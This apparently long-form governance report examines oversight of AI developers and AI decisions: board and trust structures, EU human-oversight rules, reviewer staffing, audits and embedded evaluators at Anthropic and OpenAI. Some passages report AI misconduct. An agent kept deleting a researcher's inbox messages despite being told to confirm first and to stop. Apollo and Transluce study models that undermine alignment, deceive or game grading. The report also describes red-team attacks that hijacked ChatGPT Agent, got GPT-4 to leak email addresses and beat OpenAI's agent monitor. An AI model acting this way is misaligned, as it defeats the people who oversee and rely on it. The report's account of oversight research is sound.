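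A trust can also lose its board majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break a tie. The three directors the Trust had elected therefore could not outvote the other three if the chief executive was one of them. This was before the flotation, and Anthropic planned to amend its charter again.

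### Who may overrule a release at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's prospectus, staff examine before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay it, restrict access or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board "helps oversee" this work, according to the summary in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

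The board can still stop a release, because Delaware law gives it authority over the whole business. The Trust generally cannot stop one itself. Apart from the few Risk Reports that need its approval, it acts mainly by replacing directors, who might then order a stop. This could help if the company drifted away from its mission over several years, but it is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

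Outsiders can do little if the trustees neglect their job. Sharma found that ordinary shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the votes not held by the Trust or the founders, have held them for a year, and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce it, but they are the parties an outsider would most want to challenge. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises it the way those of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

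### Meta and Alphabet

Special voting shares are common in the technology industry. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the founders' control of Anthropic with arrangements at older companies. Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive and had about 60% of the votes in 2025. Meta's directors could legally block a model he wanted to release, but he could then replace them.

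At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half the votes in 2025, but neither was chief executive. The board could therefore stop a release by siding with the founders against management. Neither company has a body above the board with a duty to put safety ahead of profit. The White House accord asks them to aim for an independent board committee, but whoever controls the votes would still elect the committee's members.

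| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | The Trust elects four; the founders' votes decide the other three | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes |
| Who can overrule executives on a release | The Safety and Security Committee or the board | The board; the Trust only in one special case | The board |
| What directors must consider on safety | Only the mission | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | The company and its shareholders |
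| Who outside the company can enforce this | California's attorney general, under the agreement | Shareholders with large enough stakes | Shareholders |

OpenAI has the strongest arrangement on paper, mainly because a named committee can halt a release. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company's directors. A company designing its own structure could combine the two by letting a committee with no members on the company's board halt releases.

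### Advisory ethics boards

Many companies prefer an ethics board, a group of outside experts who advise but cannot give orders. Google announced one with eight members in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the board on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it. The board had not yet met, so its failure is not evidence about the value of its advice. But the failure suggests that a company should consult its employees before choosing members, since their opposition can end an oversight body as quickly as opposition from management can.

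Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more useful board. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, later that month, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The resignations and the resulting publicity seem to have achieved more than the vote, but members can use this pressure only once.

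*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Google's council failed because of who its members were. Axon's board had suitable members and voted clearly, but the company was free to disregard the vote.

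A company can avoid Axon's problem without making every board decision binding. It can use the same compromise as for objections at a release gate, where the board publishes its advice and the project waits for the chief executive's written answer. For binding decisions, the board also needs funding that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the result. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts, through a separate trust. No frontier developer has given an outside ethics board similar power over model releases, and delaying a product worth billions would be much harder than judging posts after publication.

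### Pressure from investors, staff and founders

Supporters of special structures argue that these structures protect a company's mission from investors. OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence for this view. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. At an ordinary company, directors and shareholders could have made the change they wanted without asking a public official. But the nonprofit's own directors had supported the original proposal, so charity law and the two attorneys general deserve most of the credit. A company that copies the structure without similar regulatory oversight should not expect the same protection.

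Sceptics reply that these structures fail when employees, investors and founders all want the same thing. The events of November 2023 fit this view well, because employees had jobs, friendships and share sales at stake, and investors had billions. But the directors gave employees almost no explanation, so the crisis does not show how much of the revolt was inevitable. If the board had been able to point to a specific danger, it might have split the staff instead of uniting them.

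Anthropic would be a better test of whether a board or trust can stop management. Its employees may decide who fills the seventh board seat. Those who own shares could lose money if a delay disappoints investors, but many employees joined because they worry about AI risk. Nobody can know which concern would prevail, because there is no public record of the Trust opposing the founders on a major decision.

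A board can make its power to stop management easier to use. Sharma recommends clear rules for pausing and restarting work, and consequences for executives who bypass them. The chief financial officer should also calculate how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts and staff pay.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion in October and $131 billion on hand, so it could probably afford to hold back one model for three months. A company with less cash might breach its contracts by pausing, so its board would need to renegotiate them or raise more money before it had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model.

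## Staffing human review of AI decisions

Boards and release committees make a few large decisions about an AI system. Once it is in use, people much further down the organisation do most of the checking, such as the loan officer who can overrule a credit model or the insurance doctor who signs a refusal. Whether their review prevents harm depends largely on how the organisation sets up the job.

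### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the law, lists what this involves. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
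- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

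The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think a system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Reviewers therefore need a way to reach someone who can order the suspension.

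The law now postpones these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

The two articles set no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover requirements like awareness of automation bias. An inspector cannot check whether a reviewer is still sceptical at the end of a long shift as directly as pressing a stop button to test it. A deployer can measure reviewers' vigilance itself by mixing cases with known errors into the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find.

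### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions.

A reviewer has power over the outcome if they can change what happens. A broken stop button does not give them this power, and neither does a review that nobody acts on. A loan officer has it only if the bank normally lends to applicants whom the model rejected but the officer approved.

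The reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a risk and choose the right response. An officer who sees only a score does not know enough, and would also need to see the application and a list of the model's known weaknesses. A score tends to draw attention to whatever supports it, so the order in which the officer sees this information matters too. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the model's output only after they have formed their own view.

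Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. Someone who must check a hiring tool for unfairness and also invite only the strongest-looking candidates has a conflict of interest. A smaller obstacle, such as having to file a report for every override, can have a similar effect, because some reviewers will let a doubtful output stand to avoid the paperwork.

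Training can help with all four conditions, but it cannot give a reviewer the authority to override a decision or the time to read a file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely, so an organisation should not treat review as a dull task for whoever is free.

### How well people catch errors

Many laws assume that people can oversee AI decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. An organisation can evade a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything.

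Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. Most of it suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. Police in London who used live face recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding risk scores that recommended releasing defendants, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. One exception is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

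Green concludes that a government agency should have to show that its proposed form of human review works, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Companies could usefully require the same evidence that human review works before they release a system.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23).

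The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one study, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task better than the AI also know better when to distrust it.

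Newer systems have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is only a correlation, and the AI agents may have misread some papers, but it supports giving reviewers the parts of a decision where they know something the system does not, as a loan officer might after phoning an applicant's employer.

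These experiments measured average performance, but an organisation may employ reviewers mainly to prevent rare disasters. A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses and makes the routine ones slightly less accurate could still be worth having if the doctor stops one fatal mistake. The organisation would need evidence that its reviewers stop such mistakes, which average accuracy cannot provide.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from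 a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the discriminatory one.

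But even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals used their overrides partly to favour the kinds of people they already preferred, so the final decisions reflected both the AI's biases and their own.

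The experiment paid people for picking applicants who performed well but not for being fair, so they had a reason to follow an accurate but biased system. Many employers create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers such guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases, both of which would probably do more than the warning did.

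### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

An organisation can have people approve each decision before it takes effect. This suits decisions that are few, slow and hard to reverse, such as refusing a mortgage. The organisation can also let the system act while someone monitors it, which works if that person has enough time to intervene between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A third option is to set limits in advance, such as a maximum loan the system may grant, and require the system to stop or ask when it reaches them. Limits work however fast the system makes decisions, but somebody has to foresee what they should cover.

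Most systems need a mixture of oversight methods. A lender might let its model approve small loans within a fixed budget, have an officer check every refusal, and have the head of lending watch approval rates for different groups.

AI agents make it much harder to approve each action, because an agent can propose hundreds in a working session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

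Monitoring can also fail if the agent acts faster than a person can react. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

Baum and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance. Yan tested how well 113 people with no software background set such limits. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

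| How people controlled the assistant | Participants | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| Decided only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote rules in advance on spending, sending, deleting and private data | 35 | 11 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules did worst because they mostly put off deciding what to allow. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

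The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. Better detection could not have helped, because all the failures occurred when users reviewed the actions.

Nobody in this simulation could lose real money or messages, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the rule-writers and the people who approved every action was reliable. Still, the result is a good reason for an organisation to have its own specialists write the "never" rules for agents rather than leave them to each user. The software around the agent should enforce those rules, since an agent can ignore an instruction.

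Software companies are also developing alternatives to simply approving or rejecting an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms where people can review an agent's plan before it starts, edit a proposed action or redirect the agent during a task. Some agents flag uncertain or irreversible steps. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return control to a person who needs to change the details of an action. The same document cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, so they seem to have moved from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent's work.

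A sensible arrangement for an agent with access to important systems combines all three methods. Fixed limits rule out the worst actions, a person approves the plan and any irreversible step, and monitoring software pauses the agent if it does something unusual.

### How many decisions to review

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless action, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get through. Referring more actions can therefore make a system less safe.

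Suppose a company has 12 reviewers who each work six hours a day, and its AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 200 of them wrong. The reviewers have 72 hours a day between them. They can spend about 26 seconds on every decision, or just over four minutes on each of the 1,000 that look riskiest.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 26 seconds | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
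| Errors among the decisions reviewed | 200 | 120 |
| Share of these errors that reviewers catch | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 96 |
| Errors that remain | 104 + 16 = 120 | 104 |

Reviewing every decision leaves 16 more errors in place than reviewing selectively. This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the company can tell which decisions are risky. Here the riskiest tenth of the decisions contains 120 errors, or 60% of the total. If it contained fewer than 100, the company would do better to check everything. With 90, for example, selective review would catch 72.

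The calculation also assumes that extra time doubles the catch rate. With 120 errors to find, selective review is better only if reviewers catch more than two-thirds of them. Even with extra time, they may not manage this if they lack the facts they need.

A third assumption is that all errors do equal harm. A risk ranking often relies on the system's own confidence, so it can miss cases where the system is confidently wrong. If those cases mostly involve one group of applicants, most of the 80 errors outside the riskiest 1,000 would fall on that group, and no reviewer would see them.

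Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, which is unrealistic given the evidence from judges and recruiters. If they overturned 1% of the correct decisions they saw, reviewing everything would create 98 new errors, more than the 80 it would catch, while selective review would create about nine. The case for selective review is therefore stronger than it appears from the table.

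The company can guard against a bad ranking by also reviewing 100 random decisions a day from the other 9,000. That would cut the review time per decision to just under four minutes. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about 18 errors, which might be enough to reveal a type of case that the ranking misses. In the EU, the company must also check that it is allowed to leave the remaining decisions to the system, because data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means.

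### Who takes the blame when review fails

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for what an automated system did despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. One of Uber's automated test cars hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car and was supposed to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a mobile phone and that the probable cause of the crash was the failure to watch the road.

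The board also found serious failures at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one and did too little to check that operators stayed attentive.

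No Uber executive faced criminal charges, and in 2019 prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a working brake and a duty to watch the road, so she was not purely a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that made it hard to stay attentive, much like the one Sterz and colleagues describe, and had removed the co-worker who might have noticed her phone. If Uber had named a risk owner for the test programme in advance, that person would have had to justify those choices.

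Holding reviewers accountable may not make them careful. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. Green argues that requiring human oversight in government can let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto junior staff.

### Signs of token review

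In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a computer program to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

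Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not stop anyone from getting care. But patients still had to pay the bills, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal.

Reviewing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At four minutes each, it would take 20,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten doctors. Any organisation can check its own staffing by multiplying the number of cases by the time it takes to read one. If the result far exceeds the hours that reviewers work, they cannot be reading all the cases.

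An override rate near zero is another warning sign, although the system may simply be right nearly all the time. The organisation can check by planting errors. If reviewers miss half of them, the review is not working. A high override rate does not prove that review is good, so the organisation should also check what happened after a sample of overrides. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, and rotating people between tasks.

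Penalties for disagreeing or for working slowly are harder to see from outside. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these claims they had handled. In a later investigation, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, former Cigna doctor Debby Day described pressure to work faster on other kinds of cases, including a threat of dismissal. The company's dashboards listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, and colleagues told Day they could not do the job well in that time.

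An auditor should read reviewers' targets and bonus rules, and ask who benefits when reviewers approve. The auditor can also compare how much work it takes to agree with the system and to override it. If reviewers have to explain only their overrides in writing, the organisation can instead require a short explanation for a random sample of all decisions, including agreements.

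## Getting independent checks from auditors and outside evaluators

Auditors need access to a company's files to read reviewers' targets and bonus rules. The company's own auditors can usually get that access, but they report to its board and rarely speak publicly. Outsiders can speak more freely about what they find, but they usually see only what the company agrees to show them.

| Checker | What they can usually see | Whom they can usually tell |
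|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Almost anything, including confidential research | The board |
| Paid external auditors | Whatever the contract covers | The client, and the public if the client agrees |
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for someone else | Training, internal use and staff, within agreed limits | The public, after the company has removed secrets |
| Certifiers | Policies, records and interviews about how the company manages AI | The public, but only that the company meets a standard |
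| Government testers | Models before release, mostly by agreement | The company and the government, with a summary for the public |

Outsiders can also test a product without permission, as any customer could, and such audits have sometimes led companies to change their products.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier first reads the organisation's documents and then checks that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. It covers only the activities that the company put forward, and it does not show that any particular model is safe. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that the standard requires systematic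 impact assessments, but that organisations get little guidance on turning a word like "fairness" into something they can measure.

Government testers sometimes have knowledge that nobody else can use, such as classified information about weapons. They can also find ordinary flaws, as in 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the centre was testing with OpenAI's cooperation and had no power to hold the product back.

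### The stages of an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal for auditing AI inside a company in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Their audit takes place during development, when the company can still drop the product. It has five stages, which the lender in the earlier example could have applied to its credit model:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors decide which harms matter, starting from the company's own principles. Here they would include unfair refusals of people who recently moved to the country.
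2. **Mapping.** They interview staff to learn who builds, buys and uses the system and where it might fail. They would discover that nobody had the job of accepting vendor updates.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the data, the design and earlier tests. A missing record, such as a comparison of approvals by group, is already a finding.
4. **Testing.** They run the system on cases chosen to expose failures.
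5. **Reflection.** They weigh the results against the principles and agree with the product team on repairs, or advise against the launch.

In the fourth stage, someone has to decide how bad a result is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, show how the firm does this, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model email addresses and then tried to get it to reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked, 51% after they showed it one example of a model giving an address away, and 84% after three examples. Eticas puts any rate of 60% or more in its worst severity band and grades a system by its worst result, so the model got an E, the lowest grade.

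The three results average 45%. Grading on that average would have kept the model out of the worst band and hidden the most useful finding, that light pressure made the model far less cautious. Another firm could reasonably have used the average or set the cutoff at 90%. Eticas has published its thresholds for this risk but keeps most of its others private, so a client cannot easily compare Eticas's grades with another auditor's.

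### Designing internal audit for a frontier developer

Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a frontier developer that wants an internal audit team. The first is what to audit.

| Level | What the auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound and safeguards hold | Fast | High | High |
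| System | Whether access controls, monitoring, security and incident response work | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the board, release gates and routes for raising concerns work | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they soon go out of date as people find new ways to trick models, and they require scarce specialists. They also don't prevent model theft. Auditing models, systems and governance together costs the most, though a check at one level may reveal a failure at another. Since frontier developers already pay for outside tests of their models, a new audit team would probably add more by starting with systems and governance. For example, OpenAI's failure to monitor every training run was a system-level problem that no test of a finished model would have found.

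The second choice is whether to use in-house or outside auditors. Using in-house auditors exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but people may doubt their independence. Fully outsourced auditors have the opposite problem. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can then give each specialist only the access the job needs.

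Deciding how often to audit is harder for AI companies than for banks because AI models change so quickly. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so about three new models could appear between annual audits. More frequent audits keep up with the releases better but take time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different frequencies for different subjects. A company might audit its board procedures once a year, its monitoring every quarter and its model tests around each major release.

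The last choice is how much access to give auditors. Organisation charts and written policies only describe what should happen, so auditors also need interviews, incident records and, for some questions, the code, logs and models themselves. Access to this technical material allows the most thorough audits, but leaking it would also do the most damage. A developer can reduce the risk by giving auditors different levels of clearance, limiting the duration and extent of their access, or letting them examine material in a secure room from which they cannot take copies. Management should tell the board about any request it refuses, because otherwise it could easily use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing logs.

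### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A final test comes too late to prevent harm during development or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research is an evaluator that wants more access, but the Hugging Face example supports its argument.

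Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

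OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Apollo Research: six staff for four months; Transluce: a team for six weeks |
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
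| Veto over publication | None | None; the evaluators publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Timing | METR published its first results a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What evaluators may reveal about their limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether it mattered | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

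Apollo Research will look for models that try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, which examines how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of the grading.

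Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion about the promise. One advantage of a fixed scope is that everyone can see whether the evaluators answered the question. Short projects can also find a lot. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses during three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents (METR, *Updates*). The drawback is that evaluators have to ask the company for permission to follow a lead outside the agreed scope.

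Having four organisations makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on a single friendly evaluator. But if each sees a different part of the company, none may be able to judge the whole.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR has already had reason to contradict Anthropic, its host. On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report rated the risk from AI that automates research as "low", but with less confidence than before. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

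METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

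The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

The same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or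 3 times as fast.

Readers cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and METR could share its main conclusions freely and list which kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But Anthropic, the company under review, decided what counted as confidential, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

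METR had criticised Anthropic before it had this much access. Its review of the February Risk Report (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different section of the August report. The terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing.

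Access to private material was more useful to METR than permission to criticise, because without it METR could not have known that the public wording was more confident than the private analysis. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

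A disagreement about whether to release a model would be a harder test. In each of its reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low. Its verdict on the July models came 113 days after the date in question, slightly longer than the usual gap between major releases. At that speed, an embedded evaluator can correct the public record but cannot take part in a release decision.

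### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are expertise and independence, which means that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for its study, only free use of the models, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

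In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

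The point about authority is the most serious. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR has been candid about this kind of limit. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not intended to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight.

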